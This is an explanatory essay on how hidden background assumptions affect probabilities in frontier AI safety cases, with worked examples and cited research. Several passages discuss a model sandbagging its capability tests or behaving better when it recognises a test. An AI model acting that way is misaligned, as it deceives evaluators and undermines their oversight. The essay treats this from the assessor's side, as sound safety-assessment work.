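# Background Assumptions in Probabilistic AI Safety Cases, and Whether Different Assessments Can Be Compared

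## What does a probability in a safety case mean?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that people can use a system safely enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and aerospace, rail and car companies later adopted it. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Some of them would like a safety case to state the probability that its conclusion is true. That probability depends both on the evidence and on what the person assigning it assumed when reading the evidence. Many of these assumptions are never written down, so two careful people can assess the same system and report quite different probabilities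 without either having made a mistake.

### Parts and people

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, and the top-level claim is that the system meets them. The arguments break this claim into smaller ones that together imply it. The evidence (test results, expert judgments, records of how the evaluators worked) supports the smallest claims. The scope, or operating context, specifies the conditions under which the case holds, such as the version of the system, who can access it and how, the time period, and the assumptions made. A system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses nearly the same definition but allows the context to be a training run as well as a deployment.

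The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. In some industries, the regulator both reviews and decides. Feakins and fellow safety engineers would add that the work should start with the system's design and continue until its retirement, and they complain that AI researchers mostly write for the moment of release.

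Safety cases also interest companies that build products on somebody else's model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a hypothetical robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, and that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

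### An example: cyber misuse

The simplest kind of safety argument is that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with no safeguards around it. This is called an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. AISI, whose staff co-wrote the paper, calls the template a proof of concept; a full case would also have to cover things like the organisation's safety culture.

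Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and split it into one claim about known kinds of attack and another about new kinds. For known attacks, the developer looks for the easiest way the system could do damage. The paper's example is a technical non-expert trying to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the system cannot raise even that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. Evaluators cannot reasonably test this on real infrastructure, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a string hidden in a target machine, and set a threshold at the score an apprentice would get. If the system scores below that, the developer infers that it would also do poorly against real infrastructure, that it therefore gives the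 non-expert no dangerous help, and that known attacks therefore pose no unacceptable risk.

Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for those the developer relies on monitoring after release and on a procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template offers evidence for this claim without an argument connecting the two. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as systems grow more capable, so the template is better read as an example of the form than as something a developer could necessarily show about its newest model.

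### Degrees of belief

What would it mean to be 80% sure of that top-level claim? Nobody has released the same system a hundred times and counted the disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take confidence to be a subjective probability, an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true. (Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and challenging safety cases. It checks the logic of the argument and hunts for reasons to doubt it before anyone assigns a number.) Call the top-level claim C. An assessor whose confidence in C is 0.8 has a doubt of

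1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If the assessor held this belief before looking at the capture-the-flag result, 0.8 is the prior, written P(C). Call the low score E, for evidence. Two more judgments settle how far E should move the assessor: how probable a low score would be if the system really were safe, and how probable it would be if the system were dangerous. With invented values of 0.9 and 0.3, the likelihood ratio is

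P(E | C) / P(E | not C) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

A low score is three times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one. The vertical bar means "given", and a probability with a bar in it is a conditional probability. The one the assessor wants is the probability of C given E, which is the share of all the low-score possibilities in which the claim is true:

P(C | E) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92.

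Taking 0.92 as the new degree of belief, once the score is in, is what philosophers call conditionalisation.

This calculation may give a high probability even when the evidence adds very little. In Bloomfield and Rushby's model of software testing, a program that passes its tests is correct with probability 99.49%. A correct program passes with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%, a likelihood ratio of just under 3. Their inputs already imply a prior of about 98.5%, so the tests added roughly one percentage point. Even a program that fails its tests is correct with probability 59.21% in this model. They admit that they chose the inputs arbitrarily, but the example shows why they want assessors to look at the likelihood ratio (they use its logarithm, a measure from I. J. Good) before accepting a piece of evidence.

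### The conditions behind the bar

The value 0.3 is the probability that a dangerous system would score low anyway, and an assessor can't estimate it without making assumptions about the test. The assessor has to judge whether the evaluators gave the system proper tools and prompts, fine-tuned it for the task, and chose exercises that resemble real attacks rather than ones on which it was known to do badly. The system could also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An assessor who suspects a half-hearted effort might use 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the same score would then be almost no evidence that the system is safe.

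So the honest way to write the reported figure is

P(C | E, K),

where K stands for the background conditions, everything the assessor takes as given, whether or not anybody wrote it down. A single condition in K that someone can pick out, and that could be false, is an assumption, A. "The evaluators drew out the system's full capability" is an example of A.

Moving assumptions from K into the argument and supporting them with evidence helps, but even a thorough developer cannot empty K this way. For example, an independent reviewer might report that the evaluators drew out the model's full capability. That report supports the assumption only for someone who already believes certain things about the reviewer's competence and access. Supporting those beliefs takes more evidence, which also has to be interpreted. At some point people stop adding evidence, and the assumptions they still rely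 on without further support remain in K.

A more basic reason comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of confidence in a claim as the total probability of all the scenarios in which it is true. They count only scenarios consistent with "scope assumptions and background knowledge" recorded elsewhere in the case. Without some such restriction, there is no definite set of scenarios whose probabilities can be added up. They are a bit optimistic about the recording, since an assessor will always have background knowledge that the case doesn't contain.

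Goemans and colleagues are unusually open about their assumptions. At three points in their template, they leave a claim of completeness as an assumption without evidence. One is harmless, because every attack is by definition either "known" or "new". The other two are substantive. One is that only the choice of exercises and the thresholds matter in judging whether the exercises are adequate. The other is that insufficient effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the system are the only important ways to underestimate a capability. In Assurance 2.0, conditions like these go into a sideclaim, which states what must hold for one step of the argument to be sound. Other notations have their own places for them.

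Conditions can also become outdated. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged it very unlikely that the frontier models of the time could sandbag. It may have been fair to include that in K for those models, but an assessor who reuses the template for a later model has to make the judgment again, and readers could not tell from the final figure if the assessor had failed to do so.

### Two probabilities that look alike

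Some claims in a safety case are themselves about probabilities. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective that counts a risk as unacceptable if, in any year, the system has a probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A developer might claim that its system is below that threshold, and a reviewer might be 95% confident that the claim is true. The one in ten million is a limit on how often the harm happens, while the 95% is the reviewer's degree of belief that the limit holds.

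Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and their forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty. That record gives 95% confidence in the forecast, and a forecast that was itself a probability could be given a confidence level in the same way. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of 95% confidence that reliability is better than 99.9% ("three nines"), where the 99.9% is part of the claim and the 95% is the confidence in it.

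Neither number is the reviewer's overall probability of disaster. To get that, one also needs to know how bad things are if the claim is false. Suppose that in that case the yearly chance of the event is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then at most

0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. That is about 500 times the line the developer claimed to be under, and practically all of it comes from the 5% of doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument, and leave the function open. On this arithmetic the two inputs are not enough.

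Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish internal from external assessments. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the top-level claim, so the evidence and intermediate claims are probabilistic too. For some nuclear systems, for example, the top-level claim concerns the chance of failure on demand. In an external assessment, the top-level claim contains no probability ("the system is correct"), and the assessor assigns a degree of belief to it. Bloomfield and Rushby think an assessment could combine the two, treating chance events in the world internally and gaps in our knowledge externally. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which a developer follows an engineering standard that itself fixes the relevant probabilities. Aircraft software and car electronics have standards that set how much rigour a given level of risk demands, but frontier AI had none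 at the time of their paper.

A developer has some freedom to raise confidence in a claim by weakening the claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that few reviewers would believe with much confidence. "The probability of cyber harm above $X billion is no more than Z%" is weaker and easier to believe. A reader who sees only that confidence rose from 70% to 95% can't tell whether the system became safer or the claim became weaker.

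The word "confidence" can also be ambiguous. Barrett, Fox and colleagues at one point explain zero confidence as zero probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. This differs from zero probability that the claim is true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, a system can be harmless even if its safety case is terrible. From here on, "confidence" means degree of belief in the claim itself.

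### When two figures are comparable

Two probabilities are comparable if they concern the same claim about the same system over the same period, and the assessors have either assumed the same background conditions or declared any differences. Assessments can meet these conditions and still disagree, for example when an auditor gives 70% and a developer gives 95%. Two figures of 90% may not be comparable if they concern different claims or rest on different undeclared assumptions.

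Ensuring that two claims are the same is harder than it sounds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that "uplift", the help a system gives to an attacker, can have a stricter meaning near the top of an argument than further down. "Unacceptable" also needs a definition, and they suggest one of the form "more than an X% probability of losing more than $Y billion". Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take a freely downloadable model offline once others have copied it. For a safety case, it is therefore a different system from the same model behind a company's interface.

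The period a claim covers matters for similar reasons. A commenter on *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, picked out a top-level claim that deployment poses no unacceptable risk within a one-year lifetime. The one-year limit could mean that the developer would withdraw or update the system after a year, or it could only reduce what the argument had to consider. The claim's probability could differ a good deal between the two readings.

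No two assessors can work from identical background assumptions, for the reasons above, so they should declare where their assumptions in K differ. Suppose the developer states that its 95% assumes full elicitation of the system's capabilities, and the auditor states that its 70% does not. A reader can then ask each of them for a figure on the other's terms, and may find that they disagree only about the elicitation. The assessors should also say what they have counted as evidence, since one may have read a test report and cited it in E, while the other had to take the same report on trust, in K.

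### Why anyone wants the number

Bloomfield and Rushby recall the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently and a strategic failure followed. A number would at least have exposed the difference. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out too much uncertainty. According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues, a number could help AI developers decide when they have done enough safety work, which of two arguments is better, and which doubts to investigate first.

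Practitioners are mostly unconvinced by quantitative methods, though the evidence comes from a small sample. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and the other five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anybody can reliably reduce qualitative information to a single value.

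Many published AI safety cases and templates therefore give no probability for their conclusions. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one, and they treat their claims as either true or false. They acknowledge that real developers would hold such claims with varying confidence, and they leave assigning probabilities to later research. A board that approves a release based on such a document still acts on some degree of belief in C, under some K, but an outsider has no figure to compare with anyone else's.

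## What happens to the probability when a background condition is left out?

Suppose an assessor reports 99% confidence that a system is safe, and notes in the working papers that the figure is conditional on the model not having held back in its tests. The summary for the board omits this note, perhaps for brevity, or perhaps because a developer with a product to release cut it on purpose. The board now has a figure that is too high. The size of the error depends on how likely the assumption is to be false and how much the safety claim depends on it.

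### One missing assumption

Let A be the assumption that the model did not hold back. A is either true or false, so the possibilities in which the top-level claim C is true fall into two groups that don't overlap:

P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not A).

Since P(C | A) is a share of the A-possibilities, multiplying it by P(A) gives P(C and A). The same step works for the other group:

P(C) = P(C | A) P(A) + P(C | not A) P(not A).

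This is the law of total probability. Every term is also conditional on the evidence E and the rest of K, which the formula leaves out for readability.

Here is an invented example. If the model did not hold back, the assessor gives the claim a probability of 0.99. If it did, its low scores reveal little about what it can do, but the developer's safeguards might still prevent harm, so the assessor gives the claim 0.60. The assessor is 95% sure that the model did not hold back. Then

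P(C) = 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.9405 + 0.03 = 0.9705.

The assessor's doubt is 2.95%, nearly three times the 1% that the board has read. About two thirds of that doubt comes from the one case in twenty in which the model held back.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

P(C | A) − P(C) = P(not A) × [P(C | A) − P(C | not A)] = 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.0195.

An omission is therefore harmless if the assessor is practically certain of the assumption, or if the claim would be just as probable without it. For example, the assessor might not know whether the developer's servers are in Ireland or Finland, but could leave this out of the summary because it doesn't affect the claim's probability. The summary needs to include only the assumptions that are both doubtful and important to the claim.

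### Very small risks

The same omission distorts the estimate far more when the claimed risk is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) asks what a reader should believe after a scientific report has put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The formula is the same as in the example above, but A is now the soundness of the report's whole argument instead of a single assumption. The one-in-a-billion figure is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The report can't fully allow for the chance that it isn't, because that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong.

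Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The reader's probability should then be

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from two rough guesses about flaws. The careful calculation that the scientists did contributes almost nothing.

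Ord and colleagues think a one in a thousand chance of error is, if anything, too low for a serious piece of science. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the arithmetic. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put an upper bound of two in a billion per year on the probability of one way it could destroy the Earth. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about three in a thousand.

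The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to record the opposite. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. As far as anyone knows, the conclusion of the flawed argument was correct. The case supports the view of Ord and colleagues that experts overlook serious flaws, but it is also a reminder that the chance of catastrophe when an argument is flawed might be very small. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how small.

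"Probing the Improbable" works backwards from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper calls it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument. The safety report alone therefore could not establish that the risk was acceptable, although the true value may still be below 0.15%.

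More uncertainty could just as well lower a middling probability of disaster as raise it. But a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Likewise, if a safety case gives a confidence close to 1, leaving out a condition will nearly always turn out to have inflated it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a risk analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to think of any argument about the physical world reliable enough to justify a number that small as anyone's overall degree of belief. But small probabilities aren't always suspect. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people who run lotteries handle probabilities below one in a million without trouble.

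### Being 99% sure of a very safe system

Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants have the same problem. A regulator might accept that a new aircraft has at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. That claim usually rests on how thoroughly the manufacturer designed and checked the aircraft, because nobody can fly enough test flights to measure such a rate. Regulators have occasionally accepted such claims and been badly wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) asked what risk a passenger on an early flight should assume, given that history.

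Their calculation has the same form as the earlier one for a yearly risk of one in ten million. With 99% confidence in the claim, and a chance of failure no worse than one in a thousand if it is false, the chance of an accident on the next flight is at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the accepted figure. If the manufacturer did a great deal more work and claimed one in a trillion, still with 99% confidence, the bound would stay at one in 100,000. To reduce it, the manufacturer would have to make the claim less likely to be wrong, or make the aircraft less dangerous in case it is.

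The one in a thousand is a judgment, and a cautious assessor might not trust it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, had earlier worked out what follows without it. Their expert will say only one thing, that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, with doubt x. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts all the confidence, 1 − x, at exactly y, and all the doubt at a system that fails every time. The average is

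y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy.

An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands can safely claim only about one failure in 99 demands. The bound on the failure probability can never be smaller than the expert's doubt, here 1%, however low the claimed failure rate is.

The question came up in practice at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would do. At one stage, as Bishop and colleagues recall it, people seemed to reason that they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so they could treat one in 1,000 as simply true. By the formula this requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, and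 nobody had stated how confident they were. (Later testing did support one in 1,000 with high confidence.)

The 2011 paper considers its bound so severe that it is of little practical use by itself. The bound improves quickly once the system runs without failing, because a system that fails every time would have failed already. The figures below are for an expert who starts with 90% or 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.0005.

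| Demands without failure | Bound, starting from 90% | Bound, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

These figures also assume, as background conditions, that the demands are representative of real use and that somebody notices every failure. Bishop and colleagues give a simpler case in which, on the same two assumptions, 4,602 demands without failure justify 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. They point out that a real assessor would not be certain of either assumption, and so should be less than 99% confident. If an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, the tests may not be representative of real use, and passing another thousand tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

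### Choosing the conditions

Besides reporting a conditional figure as if it were unconditional, an assessor can choose unsuitable conditions, confuse supposing a condition with learning that it is true, or treat a probable condition as certain. Each of these four mistakes needs a different correction. "Conditionalisation problem" can describe them all, but it isn't an established name.

The difficulty of choosing conditions is called the reference class problem. Suppose an assessor wants to know how often models like the new one cause a serious cyber incident in their first year. In an invented record, 4 of 200 earlier models did (2%). Of the 20 that could run code without supervision, 3 did (15%). None of the developer's 10 previous models did (0%). The new model belongs to all three classes, so the assessor could report 2%, 15% or 0%, and each would be a correct conditional frequency with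 a different condition. Narrowing the class until it contains only the new model doesn't help, because the new model has no record yet.

The reference class problem affects assessors who report a degree of belief as well as those who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it arises under other interpretations of probability, and *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this argument to degrees of belief. Calling the number a degree of belief doesn't determine which facts about the world ought to constrain it. An assessor in the example above has to decide how much weight to give the 15%, however they define probability.

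Statistical methods help somewhat with the reference class problem when people make many predictions at once. But according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, they can't solve it for a single case, and a safety case is normally about a single system.

The problem also affects the correction for the chance that an argument is flawed. To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of error. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, although a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff got drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of spreadsheets in real-world use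 found error rates of around 88%. A safety case for an AI model only slightly resembles each of these, so an assessor who gives a 1% chance of a flaw should also say which class of arguments that figure came from.

### Supposing and learning

The assessor reached the 0.99 in the first example by supposing that the model did not hold back (A). When the assessor finds out that A is true, conditionalisation allows them to adopt 0.99 as their new probability only if they learn nothing else relevant.

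People rarely learn only one thing at a time. Suppose the developer's researchers fine-tune the model hard on the hacking exercises, its score barely rises, and they become certain that it was not holding back. In the process, they also discover that it is very good at persuading employees to give away their passwords, which the exercises never tested. The researchers have learned that A is true, but the probability that the system is safe should now be well below 0.99. The original 0.99 was not wrong, but it was the probability of safety given A alone, without the discovery about passwords.

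Even when there is nothing else to learn, people seem to be bad at adjusting a probability for something they only suppose. In one of three experiments in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012), Princeton undergraduates estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) a particular swing state in the 1992 presidential election. One group of 20 first saw on a website that he had won (or lost) another swing state, and gave an average probability of 0.64. A second group only supposed the same result and gave 0.53, only slightly above the 0.51 given by a third group that got no information about another state.

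The group that learned the result was also more accurate. Its average penalty score, where lower is better, was 0.18. The group that only supposed the result averaged 0.25, the same score as answering 0.5 every time. In the other two experiments, which used cards drawn from a deck, the two groups gave about the same probability on average, but the students who saw half of the card came closer to the right answers.

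These were small groups of students answering questions about elections and playing cards, and professional assessors may well do better. Still, an assessor who estimates P(C | A) and P(C | not A) has to do what the students found hard. If the effect carries over, the two values will be too close together, and the calculation will understate how much the claim depends on the assumption.

Some philosophers doubt that rational supposing has to match conditional probability at all. Wallmann and Williamson (2020), in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, imagine someone who knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and who believes on much weaker grounds, to degree 0.3, that a patient's cancer will return. Now let this person suppose that the two propositions are either both true or both false. If the person had seen no connection between them before, the conditional probability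 of rain is

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5.

The well-founded 0.7 and the poorly founded 0.3 have had equal influence on the result. Wallmann and Williamson think it must at least be permissible to stay closer to 0.7, and they prefer a version of Bayesianism that works out afresh what to believe on each body of evidence. Most people who put probabilities on safety cases use ordinary conditional probability and will probably continue to do so. But the example is a warning to an assessor who combines a well-measured failure rate with a colleague's hunch, because the formula doesn't account for how well supported each number is.

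### Assumptions that are only probable

Assessors are often fairly sure of an assumption without being certain, and it is convenient to treat the assumption as certain anyway. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out an alternative. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he says that conditionalising on a proposition is right only if one now fully believes it and its relevance to everything else has not changed.

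He borrows an example about a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. The reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and a listener initially gives each a probability of about 0.5. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes 90% sure that it's Gielgud. Something definite about the sound caused the change, but the listener couldn't put it into a sentence, so there is no sentence to conditionalise on. Jeffrey's rule is to keep the old conditional probabilities and give them new weights. In the notation used here,

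new P(C) = P(C | A) × new P(A) + P(C | not A) × new P(not A).

This formula looks like the law of total probability, but it is a rule for revising a probability after an experience. It also requires P(C | A) and P(C | not A) to be the same before and after the experience, a condition philosophers call rigidity.

Suppose a reviewer reads through transcripts of the model's tests and comes away with an uneasy feeling that it knew it was being tested. The reviewer can't point to a decisive passage, but confidence that the model did not hold back drops from 0.95 to 0.80. By Jeffrey's rule, confidence in the top-level claim drops from 0.9705 to

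0.99 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.912.

A reviewer who reasons that the model *probably* did not hold back, and then treats this as certain, will report a probability of 0.99. That leaves 1% doubt when there should be 8.8%. If several parts of the safety case depend on the same assumption, rounding it up to certainty affects each of them.

The transcripts might also violate the extra condition. If they contain fragments of attacks far more sophisticated than the model's official score suggests, the reviewer has learned something about how dangerous the model would be if it had been holding back. P(C | not A) might then fall from 0.60 to 0.30, and confidence in the claim would be 0.852. Jeffrey's rule would give the wrong answer until the reviewer replaced the old conditional probabilities.

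### When nobody knows P(C | not A)

One objection to this calculation is that P(C | not A) is often unknowable. If the model did hold back, the tests did not measure its full capabilities, and 0.60 is little more than a guess. An overall probability that relies on this guess may not improve on a conditional probability that is clearly presented as conditional.

The assessor doesn't need to make one up. A probability can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1, so the worst case is that the claim is certainly false whenever the assumption is, and the best case is that it is certainly true. In the original example this gives

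0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 at worst, and 0.9405 + 0.05 = 0.9905 at best.

If the board requires 90% confidence, the system passes even in the worst case, so the board doesn't need to debate the 0.60. If it requires 95%, the bounds don't determine whether the system passes, and the board should ask for more work on the safeguards or the assumption.

The bounds also show that 0.99 is the right unconditional figure only if the claim is just as probable when the model held back as when it didn't. Most people would think that holding back is, if anything, evidence against safety. On that view, 0.99 is the top of the range, so an assessor who omits the condition has in effect assumed the most favourable value for the unknown probability that the claim is true if the model held back.

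The worst case is much less useful for extreme claims. If the claimed risk is one in a billion and the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the bounds establish only that the risk is between about one in a billion and one in a thousand. Deciding by the upper end would rule out many activities that are probably fine. In their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues therefore wanted a less extreme worst case, and they called on companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims had been wrong, and how badly. Aviation has decades of such records, but frontier AI developers have been writing safety cases for only a few years, so for now an assessor who wants a less extreme worst case will have to defend it mostly by argument.

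A developer can also change P(C | not A) instead of estimating it. The analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did something similar by arguing first that any black holes would evaporate, and then that stable ones would be harmless or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. In the invented example, suppose the developer adds monitoring that works whether or not the model held back, which raises P(C | not A) from 0.60 to 0.90. Confidence in the claim rises from 0.9705 to 0.9855, although nobody has learned anything new about the tests. This works only if the monitoring is independent of the assumption. A monitor that relied on the same test results to decide what to look for would probably fail in the same cases.

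None of this removes the need for P(A). Its worst case is 0, which leaves the assessor with no assurance at all, and any better value rests on background conditions too. It might seem that doubts about the assumption, and then doubts about those doubts, would eventually make every figure meaningless. Ord and colleagues considered this for their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that readers should take the one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% still gives

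0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about a hundred times the figure in the report. Even very serious doubt about the correction removes only a factor of ten from it.

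## How do unstated conditions distort a figure built from many parts?

A full safety case can contain thousands of reasoning steps. To calculate the probability of the top-level claim, assessors have to combine the probabilities of many smaller claims, and every formula for doing this assumes something about how those claims depend on each other. Assessors seldom state this assumption next to the result, although changing it can raise the result from 55% to 99.7%.

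### From evidence to a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby work upwards from the evidence. The evidence first supports a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, such as "the model scored below the threshold on the hacking exercises". This supports a useful claim about what the evidence means for safety, such as "the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice". The assessor estimates the probability of the useful claim given the measured one, then multiplies it by their confidence in the sideclaim, here perhaps that the evaluators drew out the model's full capability.

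Steps higher up work in much the same way. If confidence is 0.8 in a subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, and the assessor applies a factor of 0.95 because the inference itself is slightly doubtful, confidence in the parent claim is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim counts the parent claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false, which sets P(C | not A) to 0 in the notation of the last section. The result is therefore a lower bound, and it can look odd if read as a best estimate. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis (inspecting the code without running it) gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the methods are diverse and independent,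 and get 89.5%.

But testing alone gave 95%, so adding a second line of evidence has apparently made the program less trustworthy. If the methods turn out not to be independent, the testing presumably still counts for its 95%. The total-probability formula then gives at least

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

### The same three figures, six results

Many steps have several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby take three, with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and show what different formulas make of them.

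| Formula | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All must hold; worst case for dependence |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | All must hold; independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All must hold; each later figure supposes that the earlier subclaims are true |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | The subclaims cover separate situations, weighted by importance |
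| Largest figure | max(0.90, 0.85, 0.80) | 0.90 | Any one is enough; worst case for dependence |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Any one is enough; independent |

(Their own table prints 0.80 and 0.85 in the wrong order in the weighted average, which would give 0.86.)

The sum of doubts, the product and the conditional chain all estimate the probability that every subclaim is true. If the assessor doesn't know how the three subclaims depend on each other, that probability could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. The upper limit is the probability of the least probable subclaim, since all three can't be more probable than any one of them. The sum of doubts gives the lower limit, which is exact only if no two subclaims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues, in their study of confidence in frontier AI safety cases, instead describe it as exact when the doubts are independent.

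The product of doubts is much higher because it estimates the probability that at least one subclaim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby require all the subclaims to be true before they accept an argument, but they measure confidence by counting how many of the scenarios that would make the parent claim false are ruled out by at least one subclaim. This measure is reasonable for testing and static analysis, since each supports the whole parent claim. It would be a serious mistake for "monitoring detects the attack" and "the company can switch the system off", because neither protects anyone without the other.

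The weighted average is also easy to misuse. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another, and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. This figure is correct if the claim is about the next incident, which will fall into one of the three categories. If the claim is that the engineers have all the hazards under control, every subclaim has to be true, and the probability is only about 68% if they are independent.

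### Long arguments

Barrett and colleagues used the product and the sum of doubts to calculate how confident an assessor must be in each component of a small piece of the cyber misuse case to reach 95% confidence overall. The piece has seven components, counting sideclaims. With the sum of doubts, the seven components share 5% of doubt, or 0.71% each. With the product, each needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is 0.9927. Both formulas require about 99.3% confidence in every component, and Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about future events. With 95% confidence in each component, the product would be 70%. A complete case with a hundred components would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

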